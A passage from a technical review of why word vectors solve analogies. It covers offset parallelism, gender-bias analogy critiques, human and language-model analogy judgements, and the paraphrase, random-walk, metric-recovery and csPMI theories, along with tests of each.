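Even these cosines can mislead. Suppose that all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another. Every offset from a country to a capital then points roughly the same way, including the offset from "France" to "Beijing". The vectors would separate countries from capitals without recording which capital belongs to which country. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the true offsets with shuffled ones, in which each first word has the wrong partner from the same relation. Their pairing score is the chance that two true offsets, picked at random, are more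 parallel than two shuffled offsets. It is 0.5 if the right partners make no difference and 1 if they always do. The results for Google's word2vec vectors are:

| Type of relation | Average cosine, true offsets | Average cosine, shuffled offsets | Pairing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic facts | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
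| Dictionary relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

A cosine of 0.295 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so even the offsets for inflection are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though they are much more parallel than the shuffled offsets. For encyclopedic facts, most of the agreement remains after shuffling, so it comes mainly from the separation of the two groups of words. Offsets between mismatched categories of this type were even more parallel, with an average cosine of 0.260, although the words in each pair had no particular connection. A later paper, *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021), describes the parallelism as weak but above chance.

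The two measures can rank models differently. ConceptNet Numberbatch is a set of word vectors that also draws on a database of general knowledge. Its accuracy on the inflection questions was only 36%, about half that of word2vec, but its pairing score was higher than word2vec's, at 0.924. Its offsets therefore distinguish true pairs better, even though accuracy alone would suggest that it represents grammar worse.

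A theory of word vectors thus needs to explain only a modest common component in the offsets for each relation, rather than the exact parallelograms that the famous examples suggest. This component is strongest for grammatical relations and nearly absent for synonyms and opposites.

### The programmer and the homemaker

The exclusion rule also affected a well-known claim about gender bias. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported that, with Google's word2vec vectors, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" gave "homemaker" and "father is to doctor as mother is to what?" gave "nurse". People inside and outside the field have often repeated such examples as evidence of sexism in word vectors.

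Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the program could not have given the unbiased answer, "computer programmer", because it excluded words that appeared in the question. When they allowed those words, the answer became "computer programmer", and "he is to doctor as she is to what?" gave "doctor" instead of "nurse".

This doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased, since without the exclusion rule the test nearly always repeats a word from the question. Nissim and colleagues found that dropping the rule reduced accuracy on Google's questions from 74% to 21%, mostly because of answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king". Neither version of the test is a good way to detect bias, because the rule forces a different word even when the same word would be the best answer, and without the rule the test tends to repeat a given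 word even when there is a real difference.

Researchers' choices can also affect the results. Nissim and colleagues describe how Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" after accidentally reversing the query. The vectors had given "police" as the answer for "black". Manzini and colleagues later replaced their examples, but when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the new answers, it ranked 7,172nd on average.

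Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated whole pairs of words whose offsets were close to the one between "she" and "he", and asked ten people to judge each pair. Of the top 150 pairs, at least five judges rated 29 as stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and 72 as appropriate, such as "queen" and "king". This method avoids hand-picked questions, but it can't pair a word with itself. It also needs a limit on the distance between the two words, because without one, the best partner for most words was "her". Nissim and colleagues showed that changing this limit and the size of the vocabulary changed the partner for "doctor" from "nurse" to "midwife", "gynecologist" or even "doctors".

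The strongest evidence of bias in word vectors doesn't involve analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far the vectors for occupations lay towards "she" or "he", and found a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are. The occupations' positions in word2vec and GloVe also had a correlation of 0.81. No exclusion rule affects these figures. Nissim and colleagues agree that word vectors contain human biases, and object only to using analogies to demonstrate them.

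### How people judge relations

Rumelhart and Abrahamson meant the parallelogram as a model of human thought, so its fit to people's judgements also matters. Chen and colleagues asked 823 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in two word pairs were. They then compared the average ratings for 6,200 such pairings with the cosines between offsets in word2vec and GloVe. The cosines matched the ratings best for relations such as that between a person and a tool ("soldier" and "gun"). They did not match the ratings at all for similar words, for opposites, or for things paired with a quality they lack, such as "fire" and "cold". This roughly agrees with the results on BATS, where synonyms and opposites also did badly.

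People's judgements of relations can depend on the order in which they see the word pairs, as their judgements of single words can. When people saw "angry" and "smile" before "exhausted" and "run", they rated the similarity of the two relations 4.76 on average. In the opposite order, the average was 2.36. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who start with "angry" and "smile" think of something an angry person doesn't want to do, which also fits an exhausted person and running. Those who start with "exhausted" and "run" may think of running as a cause of exhaustion, which doesn't fit the other pair because smiling doesn't cause anger. Order made a statistically significant difference in 77 of 500 randomly chosen comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 25. A symmetric measure such as cosine gives the same score in either order, so it cannot reproduce these differences.

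Another experiment tested whether people's ratings of analogies obey the triangle inequality. "Nurse is to patient as mother is to baby" is a good analogy, because both pairs involve care. "Mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole" is also good, because both pairs involve parents and young. But "nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole" is poor. For 12 such sets of three pairs, 60 people gave the two good analogies average ratings of 5.44 and 5.43, and the poor one 2.99. Scores from word2vec and GloVe did not differ significantly between the good and poor analogies.

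Chen and colleagues conclude that better vectors cannot overcome either problem. They are right about order, but their claim about the triangle inequality is too strong if cosine is the measure. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the three ratings become 0.74, 0.74 and 0.33. If two cosines are 0.74, the third can be as low as 0.09, so 0.33 is possible. An offset for "mother" and "baby" could lie between the other two offsets and share part of its direction with each, though the vectors that Chen and colleagues tested aren't arranged this way. The sets were chosen to produce the effect, so they don't show how common it is.

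### How people complete analogies

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, studied how people complete analogies rather than how they judge them, collecting 26,265 human answers to 846 problems. The parallelogram predicted the most popular answers fairly well, but a simpler rule, choosing a word similar to b and ignoring the relation, fitted the full range of answers better. They concluded that the parallelogram may not be a good model of how people produce analogies.

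Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, suggest that people may be poor at producing analogies even though they recognise good ones. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models and had 390 people rate a large sample of the human and machine answers. Raters scored the answers of five of the six models higher than the human answers, but by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models answered "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62.

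To see what made answers better, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between the two offsets in GloVe. The more closely the models' answers to a problem fitted the parallelogram relative to the human answers, the larger the models' advantage in the ratings. Answers that used rarer words also did better. Similarity to b was associated with a slightly smaller advantage.

The models' advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers to each problem. No model then did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse. The models had done better overall because people gave many less common, weaker answers. The most common answers made up only 64% of people's responses, compared with 85% of the models'. Even among the most common answers, those that fitted the parallelogram better received higher ratings.

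Similarity to b still predicted the full range of answers better, for models as well as people, as measured by the average rank each rule gave the answers. But this average depends heavily on a few bad misses when the vocabulary has 2.2 million words, and 1% of the human answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's average rank. The parallelogram placed more of the human answers near the top of its list, and similarity to b overtook it only at the 33rd place.

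These results are better evidence that good analogies tend to form parallelograms than that people or models use parallelograms to find them. The fit in GloVe predicted the ratings better than the fit in the language models' own internal vectors did, so the models need not have used parallelograms to find their answers. The relationship is also weak, since the correlation between the ratings and the cosine of the offsets was 0.19 across the rated analogies, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation.

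Liu and colleagues strengthened the pattern by training a single transformation of all the GloVe vectors on 123,454 other analogies. The share of human answers that the parallelogram ranked first rose from 4.8% to 9.8%, and its predictions also matched the ratings better. GloVe's vectors therefore contain information about relations that their plain offsets do not fully capture. The original, weaker parallelograms arose from co-occurrence counts alone, but the improved ones came from training on analogies.

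## The attempt to derive analogy from paraphrase

If co-occurrence counts alone can produce parallelograms, something in the counts must make the offsets of analogous pairs agree. Allen and Hospedales attribute this agreement to paraphrase, in which one word stands in for a set of words. They extend this idea to statements such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" and prove that the PMI vectors of the four words form a parallelogram, apart from some error terms. The algebra is correct, but it is still an open question whether real analogies meet the proof's main condition, and whether that condition explains the parallelogram or only restates it.

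### From paraphrase to analogy

Gittens and colleagues had already suggested that the two words in each pair of an analogy differ by the same extra words. For example, if "king" paraphrases {"man", "royal"} and "queen" paraphrases {"woman", "royal"}, adding the vector for "royal" should turn "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen". This explanation requires a word for every difference, but "royal" describes the difference between "man" and "king" only crudely, and no obvious English word describes the difference between "walk" and "walked".

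Allen and Hospedales get around this by allowing several words on both sides. Two sets of words, W and W*, paraphrase each other if they induce nearly the same distribution, so that

$$\rho_c=\log\frac{p(c\mid W_*)}{p(c\mid W)}$$

is small for every context word c. Neither set has to match a single word or make sense as a phrase. The algebra behind the one-word paraphrase lemma then gives

$$\sum_{w\in W_*}\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\sum_{w\in W}\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)+\rho_c+(\sigma_c-\sigma^*_c)-(\tau-\tau^*)$$

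Here σ and τ measure the dependence between the words in W, and σ* and τ* do the same for W*. If W is {b, a*} and W* is {b*, a}, moving a to the other side gives

$$\mathrm{PMI}(b^*,c)=\mathrm{PMI}(a^*,c)-\mathrm{PMI}(a,c)+\mathrm{PMI}(b,c)+\text{errors}$$

Without the errors, this is the calculation in the vector-offset test. The vectors of the four words therefore form a near-parallelogram if {b, a*} paraphrases {b*, a} and the words in each set depend on each other in much the same way.

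Allen and Hospedales define a word transformation to connect paraphrases between mixed pairs with what people mean by "a is to a* as b is to b*". A transformation from x to x* consists of words to add and words to subtract. It works if x together with the added words paraphrases x* together with the subtracted words. Adding "royal" to "man", for instance, narrows the contexts of "man" to those that suit "king". There is no direct way to remove a word from a context in a text, so subtracting a word from one side means adding it to the other. Allen (2019), in *explaining analogies explained*, compares this to arithmetic, where 8 and 5 can be made equal by subtracting 3 from the 8 or adding 3 to the 5.

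Allen and Hospedales define an analogy as two pairs of words that share a transformation. One transformation that always turns a into a* is to add a* and subtract a, because this only requires {a, a*} to paraphrase {a*, a}, which is the same set. They also show that, up to dependence error, any transformation that works for one pair in an analogy works for the other. Adding a* and subtracting a must therefore also turn b into b*, which means that {b, a*} paraphrases {b*, a}, the condition for the parallelogram.

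### King and queen

In the standard example, the claim is that {"man", "queen"} paraphrases {"king", "woman"}, meaning that passages that mention a man and a queen should contain the same other words, in the same proportions, as passages that mention a king and a woman. This is plausible because both involve royalty, a male and a female.

The toy table shows how the errors can cancel. As before, adding PMI vectors means multiplying the ratios behind them.

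| | he | she | crown | bread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king × woman | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| man × queen | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The averages are below 1, so neither sum lies on the surface of possible PMI vectors. Suppose the words in each set are independent near each context word, which makes both σ terms zero. Then τ is log 0.82, or −0.20, for both sets, because "king" and "woman" occur together 18% less often than chance predicts, and so do "man" and "queen". Each sum is therefore wrong by 0.20 in every entry, but the errors are equal, so they cancel. The two sets also induce identical distributions, so the paraphrase error is zero.

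A one-word paraphrase has only one σ and one τ, which measure different things and could cancel only by luck. In an analogy, each error term has a counterpart of the same kind. Allen and Hospedales use the trivial analogy "man is to king as man is to king" to prove that large errors can cancel. The two words may depend strongly on each other, but the dependence is the same on both sides, so the total error is zero. The example doesn't show how well the errors cancel in analogies with four different words.

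Word2vec's shift does always cancel. Each side of the equation has two vectors, so each contains log *k* twice.

The condition also stays the same whichever word is missing. "Man is to woman as king is to queen" and "king is to man as queen is to woman" involve the same two sets, so the total error has the same size. Yet Linzen found that reversing questions changed accuracy a great deal. Allen suggests that the missing word may depend less on its partner in one direction, or that its vector may lie in a less crowded region. The second explanation is more convincing, because reversal changes only the sign of the total error. If the right answer is equally far from the computed point both ways, any change in accuracy must come from the other words nearby.

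### Explanation or restatement

Word transformations add little to the proof. Since a* and a can always serve as the added and subtracted words, the definition of an analogy reduces to one paraphrase between {b, a*} and {b*, a}. Allen writes that in moving from paraphrases to transformations "nothing changes other than perspective". The definition does not specify the relation between the words, such as being the capital of a country or the past tense of a verb.

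The argument isn't circular, however, because the paraphrase concerns the text around two words that occur together, while the parallelogram concerns the vectors of four separate words. The paraphrase could be tested without training any vectors, and it could turn out to be false. But the proof defines analogies as statements that meet the paraphrase condition, so it assumes, without giving a reason, that the statements people recognise as analogies meet it.

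Treating paraphrase as the cause also has a problem. In the toy table, the four words form an exact parallelogram regardless of which words appear near "man" and "queen" when the two occur together, because the table only records how each word behaves with each context word. In principle, one could rearrange a text so that different words surround "man" and "queen" when they occur together, while every pair of words co-occurs as often as before. The paraphrase error would change, the dependence error would change by the opposite amount, and the PMI vectors would stay the same. Word2vec trains on the same pairwise information, so joint occurrences of three words can affect its vectors only through the pair counts.

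More likely, the paraphrase and the parallelogram have a common cause. In the toy example, "queen" differs from "king" just as "woman" differs from "man", and this alone makes the vectors form a parallelogram. The paraphrase follows only if we also assume that words are independent near each context word. Analogies also survive when researchers remove the word pairs involved from the training text, which fits this view.

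*Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts* (2023) extends the argument to the variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, and to vectors learned with attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different words. The paper keeps the same definition of paraphrase between sets, so the same doubts apply. Allen expects the theory to hold in other fields where people have used word2vec, such as materials science and social networks, because nothing in the proof is specific to language.

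### A test on Wikipedia text

Fournier and Dunbar tested the condition on text8, the Wikipedia sample that Allen and colleagues used. They chose settings that make word2vec fit PMI as directly as possible. They used vectors of 500 numbers and one random pair for each real pair, drew random words in proportion to their raw frequency, and did not skip common words.

Fournier and Dunbar first checked whether compression is linear enough for the theorem to apply to trained vectors. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they projected the PMI vector with the least-squares formula and compared the result with the word's actual vector. The correlation averaged 0.64 and was mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. For "king" it was 0.825, among the highest. They accept that compression may be linear enough. Their method may understate the match, since they set the PMI of pairs that never co-occur to zero,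 as if those pairs occurred exactly as often as chance predicts.

The paraphrases did much worse. Only 16% of the word sets that the BATS analogies require, such as {"king", "woman"}, ever occurred together within the five-word window. The rest had no induced distribution to compare. Yet vectors trained on the same text with the same window scored about as well on BATS as one would expect.

For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar counted which words appeared at the centre of a window containing both words of the set. Each error therefore had 71,290 entries, one for each context word. The table shows the lengths of the errors across the 30 relations they report.

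| Error | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 97 | 432 |
| Dependence, all four terms combined | 514 | 1,302 |
| Total | 539 | 1,416 |

The paraphrase error was smaller than the dependence error in every relation. But the errors' lengths were fairly similar across relations whose accuracy on the analogy test differed greatly, so they don't explain which analogies succeed.

To judge whether the paraphrase error was small enough, Fournier and Dunbar compared each set with all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most common words. If small paraphrase errors explain why the test finds the right answer, the true partner should be among the closest pairs. For grammatical relations, its median rank was between 1.5 million and 6.8 million, depending on the relation. Across all 30 relations, average ranks ran from about 0.7 million to 52 million. Even among pairs containing at least one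 of its words, the true partner ranked very low. They conclude that paraphrases do not explain analogies.

A rank of 2 million out of 100 million is in the top 2%, so the true partners were usually much closer than random pairs. This is some evidence for the theory, but far too little, because at that rank about 28 pairs were closer for every word in the vocabulary.

The measurements also have weaknesses. Fournier and Dunbar replaced the logarithm of zero with the logarithm of 10⁻¹⁵, which is −34.5. A context word that appeared with only one of the two sets therefore added an error of 34.5, and about 26 such words would produce a paraphrase error of length 177. In a text this small, the lengths may mostly reflect how many context words happened to appear with only one set.

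The ranking is also flawed because, as the paper describes it, the comparison used the probability of a pair given a context word, not the probability of the context word given the pair. The two differ by how common the pair is, which Allen and Hospedales deliberately leave out of their definition.

### Replies to the test

The theorem concerns true probabilities, and Allen and Hospedales assume a text and a window large enough for every small set of words to occur together. On this view, "king" and "woman" have a joint distribution in the language even if they never occur together in text8, and the pair counts, which are much less sparse, can still reflect it. Allen also warns that error terms based on three words at a time are especially prone to sampling error. These points mean that the missing 84% of sets don't count against the theorem, but they also leave little evidence that the paraphrase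 errors are small.

Allen and Hospedales calculated the errors for "man is to king as woman is to what?" on text8, and the total was smallest for "queen". This is weak support for their derivation, because the errors for any candidate word always add up to the gap between that word and the point computed from the other three. The smallest total therefore only means that "queen" was the closest word to that point.

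Fournier and Dunbar's figures count against another possible reply, that the paraphrase and dependence errors cancel each other. If they did, the total error would be shorter than the dependence error, but it was slightly longer in all 30 relations.

Compression could also remove the errors. Fournier and Dunbar measured them over 71,290 entries, while the trained vectors had only 500, so much of the error could lie in directions that training discards. Projecting the errors onto the directions that training keeps, then measuring them, would test this. If the discarded part is only sampling noise, the errors don't contradict the theory. But if it is a real difference between the two sets, compression produces the parallelogram without a paraphrase, which Allen and Hospedales class as a false positive.

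Fournier and Dunbar's results therefore undercut the claim that the theorem explains how word2vec solves analogies in practice, though they don't refute the theorem itself. A much larger text would give a fairer test. Fournier and Dunbar add that explaining success on the vector-offset test would not be enough, because that success mostly reflects similarity. A good theory should also explain the weak agreement in direction that Fournier and colleagues measured separately.

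### What the definition leaves out

In his thesis, Allen considers exact parallelograms unlikely because they would require strong independence. He attributes the deviations to word statistics, not to a fault in the vectors. He also lists several things the theory doesn't explain, including why the test has to exclude the words in the question.

That rule is needed because the errors are large. The distance from b to the computed point is the length of the offset from a to a*, while the distance from b* to that point is the length of the total error. When b was allowed as an answer, Linzen's models returned it in 93% of cases, which for vectors of length 1 means that the error was longer than the offset. The error for the right answer is "small" only compared with the errors for other candidates.

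Allen also doubts that the definition fits every relation. A transformation leads to a single answer, apart from synonyms, but the relation between a state and its cities has many answers. Two words can also be related in more than one way. A kitten is the young of a cat and is smaller than a cat, but the single offset between "kitten" and "cat" cannot represent the two relations differently.

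## Explanations from probability ratios and hidden spaces of meaning

Four PMI vectors can form a parallelogram without any paraphrase. It is enough that every context word *x* satisfies

$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{king})}{p(x\mid \text{queen})}=\frac{p(x\mid \text{man})}{p(x\mid \text{woman})}$$

This is plausible. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, note that both ratios should be above 1 for words such as "he" and "Henry", below 1 for "she" and "dress", and close to 1 for "food". The idea goes back to GloVe, whose makers used probability ratios to tell "ice" from "steam". The parallelogram follows in three lines:

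$$\begin{aligned}
\log p(x\mid \text{king})-\log p(x\mid \text{queen})&=\log p(x\mid \text{man})-\log p(x\mid \text{woman})\\
\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},x)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},x)&=\mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},x)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{woman},x)\\
\mathbf{king}-\mathbf{queen}&=\mathbf{man}-\mathbf{woman}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line takes logarithms, the second subtracts log p(x) from all four terms, and the third collects the entries for every context word into vectors. In the toy table, both ratios are 4 for "he", 0.25 for "she", and 1 for "crown" and "bread", so both offsets are (1.39, −1.39, 0, 0).

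Every step also works in reverse, so full PMI vectors form a parallelogram if and only if the ratios match. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, prove the same equivalence for word2vec vectors that fit PMI exactly, provided the context vectors span the whole space.

The argument doesn't explain why the ratios should match. GloVe's design doesn't either, because Pennington and colleagues simply chose to represent a ratio by the difference between two vectors. Arora and colleagues object that this choice assumes the linear pattern it is supposed to explain.

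The explanation also doesn't show why short vectors do well on analogies despite the error that compression adds. Real probability ratios match only roughly, and compressing PMI into a few hundred dimensions makes the error larger. When Arora and colleagues fitted short vectors to PMI, the average error was 17%. The best and second-best answers to an analogy are usually close together, so errors of this size could easily lead to the wrong word.

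### A drifting topic

Arora and colleagues treat a text as the output of a random process. A topic vector **t**, which represents what the text is about, moves in small random steps through a space of *d* dimensions. At each step the process produces a word, and the probability of a word with the vector **w** is proportional to e^(**w**·**t**). Words whose vectors point towards **t** are therefore the most likely, and neighbouring words in the text share almost the same topic. The main assumption is that the word vectors are isotropic, favouring no direction over any other. Their lengths vary, which allows some words to be much more common than others.

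To turn e^(**w**·**t**) into a probability, one divides it by its total over all words, Z. Since the word vectors favour no direction, every topic has about equally many words near it, and Z is nearly the same for all topics. The probability that two words *w* and *c* occur next to each other is then the average of e^((**w**+**c**)·**t**) over all topics, divided by Z². The dot product in the exponent roughly follows a bell curve with variance ‖**w**+**c**‖²/d, and for a bell curve centred on zero this average is e raised to half the variance. The result, together with the matching one for single words, is

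$$\log p(w,c)\approx\frac{\lVert\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{c}\rVert^2}{2d}-2\log Z,\qquad \log p(w)\approx\frac{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}{2d}-\log Z$$

Subtracting the two single-word terms from the first leaves PMI(w,c) ≈ **w**·**c**/d. Levy and Goldberg needed vectors with about as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words to get a dot product equal to PMI. Here a few hundred dimensions are enough, because the theory assumes that the text came from a space with that many dimensions.

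For analogies, Arora and colleagues assume that the ratios match approximately. For each pair (a, b) in a relation, the ratio p(x|a)/p(x|b) is a pattern ν(x) that belongs to the relation, multiplied by noise that belongs to the pair. Taking logarithms gives one equation for each context word:

$$\tfrac1d\,\mathbf{x}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})=\log\nu(x)+\text{noise}$$

With Arora and colleagues' vocabulary of 68,430 words, this is a linear regression with 68,430 equations and only *d* unknowns, the entries of the offset, so most of the noise averages out. They prove that the relative error is multiplied by about √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of words. With 300 dimensions, that factor is about one fifteenth.

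This explains well why compression helps, but it assumes that the noise is unrelated to the word vectors, which may often be false. For instance, "queen" is also the name of a rock band, so it is unusually common near many musical words, and an error shared by similar words won't average out. The theory also still assumes the matching ratios without explaining them.

Arora and colleagues tested the model on 3 billion words of Wikipedia. For 1,000 random topics, Z was mostly within 10% of its average. They then found the single direction that best fitted the offsets in each relation of Google's analogy set. The offsets had an average cosine of 0.51 with this direction and 0.035 with the next best. If the offsets had nothing else in common, the cosine between two of them would be about 0.26, which is close to the weak agreement that Fournier and colleagues measured. But the test did not include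 shuffled pairs for comparison, so part of the shared direction may only separate one group of words from another.

### Is the space really even?

Allen and colleagues object that PMI vectors cannot be isotropic, because they lie on a curved surface that never enters the regions where all entries are positive or all are negative. This is true but only slightly weakens the case for the isotropy assumption, because those two regions are a tiny share of all directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The assumption also concerns the low-dimensional word vectors, not the PMI vectors. Mimno and Thompson's finding that word2vec's target vectors mostly point in roughly the same direction is a more serious problem.

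Arora and colleagues anticipated doubts of this kind. They point out that the proofs need only two weaker properties: Z must be nearly constant, and the word vectors must not be too flat in any direction. Both can be measured and allow words to form clusters. Z was also fairly constant for other kinds of word vectors, though more clearly for GloVe than for word2vec.

Another objection is that the PMI table's eigenvalues are unequal. In a perfectly even space no direction is stronger than another, so the table should have *d* equal eigenvalues. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) shows that the eigenvalues from Wikipedia are spread over a broad range. Arora and colleagues' own vectors are uneven too, with a strength of 11 in the weakest direction against a typical strength of 34.3. The eigenvalues of the PMI table scale with the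 squares of these numbers, so the smallest would be about a tenth of the average. The theorem about noise can tolerate this, since it only needs the weakest direction to be a fixed fraction of the typical one.

The strongest eigenvectors of the PMI table line up with the meanings that analogies involve. Korchinski and colleagues also object that this would be a strange coincidence if the shape of the hidden space had nothing to do with relations between words. The weaker assumptions don't resolve this more basic objection, so Korchinski and colleagues replace the even space with a list of attributes for each word.

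Finally, the theory gives each word one vector for both roles, which conflicts with the negative eigenvalues of real PMI tables. Under the model, every word would have to occur near itself at least as often as chance predicts, but "Hong" presumably does not. This conflict made little difference in Allen and colleagues' experiment.

The model also ignores word order. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why their vectors scored lower than word2vec on grammatical analogies (61% correct, compared with 68%), although the vectors scored higher on analogies of meaning. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) adds syntax to the model and uses the extended model to derive a new way of combining word vectors.

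### Recovering distances in a space of meaning

Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2016), in *Word Embeddings as Metric Recovery in Semantic Spaces*, start from the assumption, drawn from psychology, that concepts are points in a Euclidean space where straight-line distance reflects similarity. Text provides indirect measurements of those distances, which word2vec and GloVe use to reconstruct the space.

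The psychological evidence comes partly from Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who found that people solving analogies chose a wrong answer exponentially less often the farther it lay from the ideal point. They also taught people about imaginary animals, and the answers to analogies about these animals fitted a Euclidean space too. In 1983 Sternberg and Gardner extended the idea to other puzzles. To continue "penny, nickel, dime", a person would take another step in the same direction, to "quarter". To decide whether "deer", "dog" or "fish" belongs with "horse" and "zebra", a person would choose the word nearest to the midpoint between them.

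Hashimoto and colleagues checked whether co-occurrence counts behave like distances. PMI had a correlation of 0.75 with human ratings of word pairs in the MEN set. They then used two older tests of whether a set of similarities could come from points in a Euclidean space:

| Source of similarities | Reciprocity | Centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Expected for points in a Euclidean space | above 0.5 | about 1 to 3 |
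| Three large text collections | 0.62 to 0.73 | 2.21 to 2.66 |
| Human word associations | 0.48 | 1.51 |

Reciprocity is the share of words that are the nearest neighbour of their own nearest neighbour. Centrality rises when a few words are the nearest neighbours of many others, as "fruit" might be for "apple", "pear" and "plum". Centrality exceeds 10 for strict hierarchies that don't fit into a Euclidean space. The text collections pass both tests, but the tests use only nearest neighbours, so they could miss distortions over longer distances.

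The theory's main result concerns a random walk in which the chance of moving from one word to the next depends on the distance between them. Over a sufficiently long window, the exact rule for a single step stops mattering. Many small steps add up to a bell curve, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance with a minus sign. So if **w** and **c** are the positions of two words in the space, and X is the number of times they co-occur, −log X approaches ‖**w** − **c**‖² plus one adjustment for each word. Since

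$$-\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{c}\rVert^2=2\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}-\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2$$

and each of the last two terms depends on a single word, GloVe's biases can absorb them. Fitting GloVe then amounts to a weighted form of multidimensional scaling, the method with which Rumelhart and Abrahamson had placed their animals. If the space exists and the vectors have the right number of dimensions, the true positions minimise GloVe's loss. Word2vec has no biases, so it needs the additional assumption that each word's distance from the origin matches its frequency in a particular way.

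As a test, Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2015), in *Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes*, fitted distances directly to the counts. The resulting vectors scored 73.7% on Google's analogies, against 73.3% for word2vec and 71.7% for GloVe. Distances are therefore a workable way to summarise the counts, though other summaries work about as well.

If "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram in the hidden space, the walk makes their probability ratios match, apart from a constant factor. But the theory doesn't explain why the words in an analogy should form a parallelogram in that space.

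Hashimoto and colleagues stress that the random walk is a tool for studying the problem, not a model of language. Their 2015 paper lists two flaws in the walk. The topic of the text is lost whenever the walk reaches a word like "the", and frequent words have to lie close to all other words. They fix both by using a walk over hidden topics instead of words, which brings the theory close to Arora and colleagues' model without requiring topics to be evenly spread.

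The repair doesn't help with pairs such as "Hong" and "Kong". If each word occurs near the other more often than near itself, "Hong" would have to be closer to "Kong" than to itself. The adjustments for single words can't fix this, because they add up to the same total whether each word is paired with itself or with the other.

Human associations are also hard to fit into a Euclidean space. In the data Nematzadeh and colleagues used, more than 85% of word pairs were at least ten times as strongly associated in one direction as in the other. They converted the dot products of word vectors into conditional probabilities, which can differ by direction, but the vectors still could not reproduce how people's associations violate the triangle inequality. A Euclidean space might therefore describe word statistics fairly well but describe human associations poorly.

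### Equal sides

Ethayarajh and colleagues approach the parallelogram through the lengths of its sides. Their theory uses a version of PMI shifted by how often the two words co-occur:

$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y)=\log\bigl[p(x\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The last form is the easiest to interpret. It is high when each word is likely to appear near the other.

To connect this with distance, they assume that the vectors fit PMI exactly and that every context vector is the word's target vector multiplied by the same positive number λ. The squared distance between two words then depends only on PMI values, and word2vec's shift of log *k* cancels:

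$$\lambda\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2=\mathrm{PMI}(x,x)+\mathrm{PMI}(y,y)-2\,\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\bigl[p(x\mid x)\,p(y\mid y)\bigr]-\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)$$

If every word is also equally likely to occur near itself, the first term on the right is a constant, and pairs with equal csPMI are equally far apart. By the theorem, the four word vectors form a parallelogram exactly when "king" and "queen" have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman", "king" and "man" have the same csPMI as "queen" and "woman", and all four vectors lie in one plane.

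The last condition is necessary because equal sides don't guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. Folding a paper square along its diagonal keeps the sides the same length, but the corners no longer lie in a plane. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) already included the condition in the version they presented as a conference poster. The condition makes the theorem less simple than it looks, because checking it requires the words' probabilities with every context word, not just their probabilities with each other.

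Even in a plane, a four-sided figure whose opposite sides are equal in length need not be a parallelogram. Suppose "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 1), "man" at (3, 1) and "woman" at (4, 0). The opposite sides are equal, but the offset from "king" to "queen" is (1, 1) and the offset from "man" to "woman" is (1, −1), so two of the sides cross, as in a bow tie. Comparing the diagonals as well would rule out such cases in any number of dimensions, because the squared lengths of the diagonals add up to the same total as those of the four sides only in a parallelogram.

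The assumptions are also strong. Assuming that context vectors are a multiple of target vectors rules out the flipped signs that negative eigenvalues require. To support the assumption that all words are equally likely to occur near themselves, Ethayarajh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.825 between a word's frequency and how often it occurs near itself. This is weak support, because common words would occur near themselves more often by chance alone. In a revised version of the paper, they state these assumptions, which they did not do in the poster, and reply that idealised conditions can help to explain a pattern without holding exactly. They defend the exact fit to PMI by arguing that most analogies in the tests use frequent word pairs, which word2vec fits better.

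If all words are equally likely to occur near themselves, rare words must have longer vectors than common ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this to explain why addition works without any weighting, since the sum of "the" and "apple" ends up closer to "apple". In Arora and colleagues' model, common words have the longer vectors, so the two theories can't both be right about the same vectors. Arora and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between squared length and the logarithm of frequency in their own vectors, but a much weaker one in other kinds.

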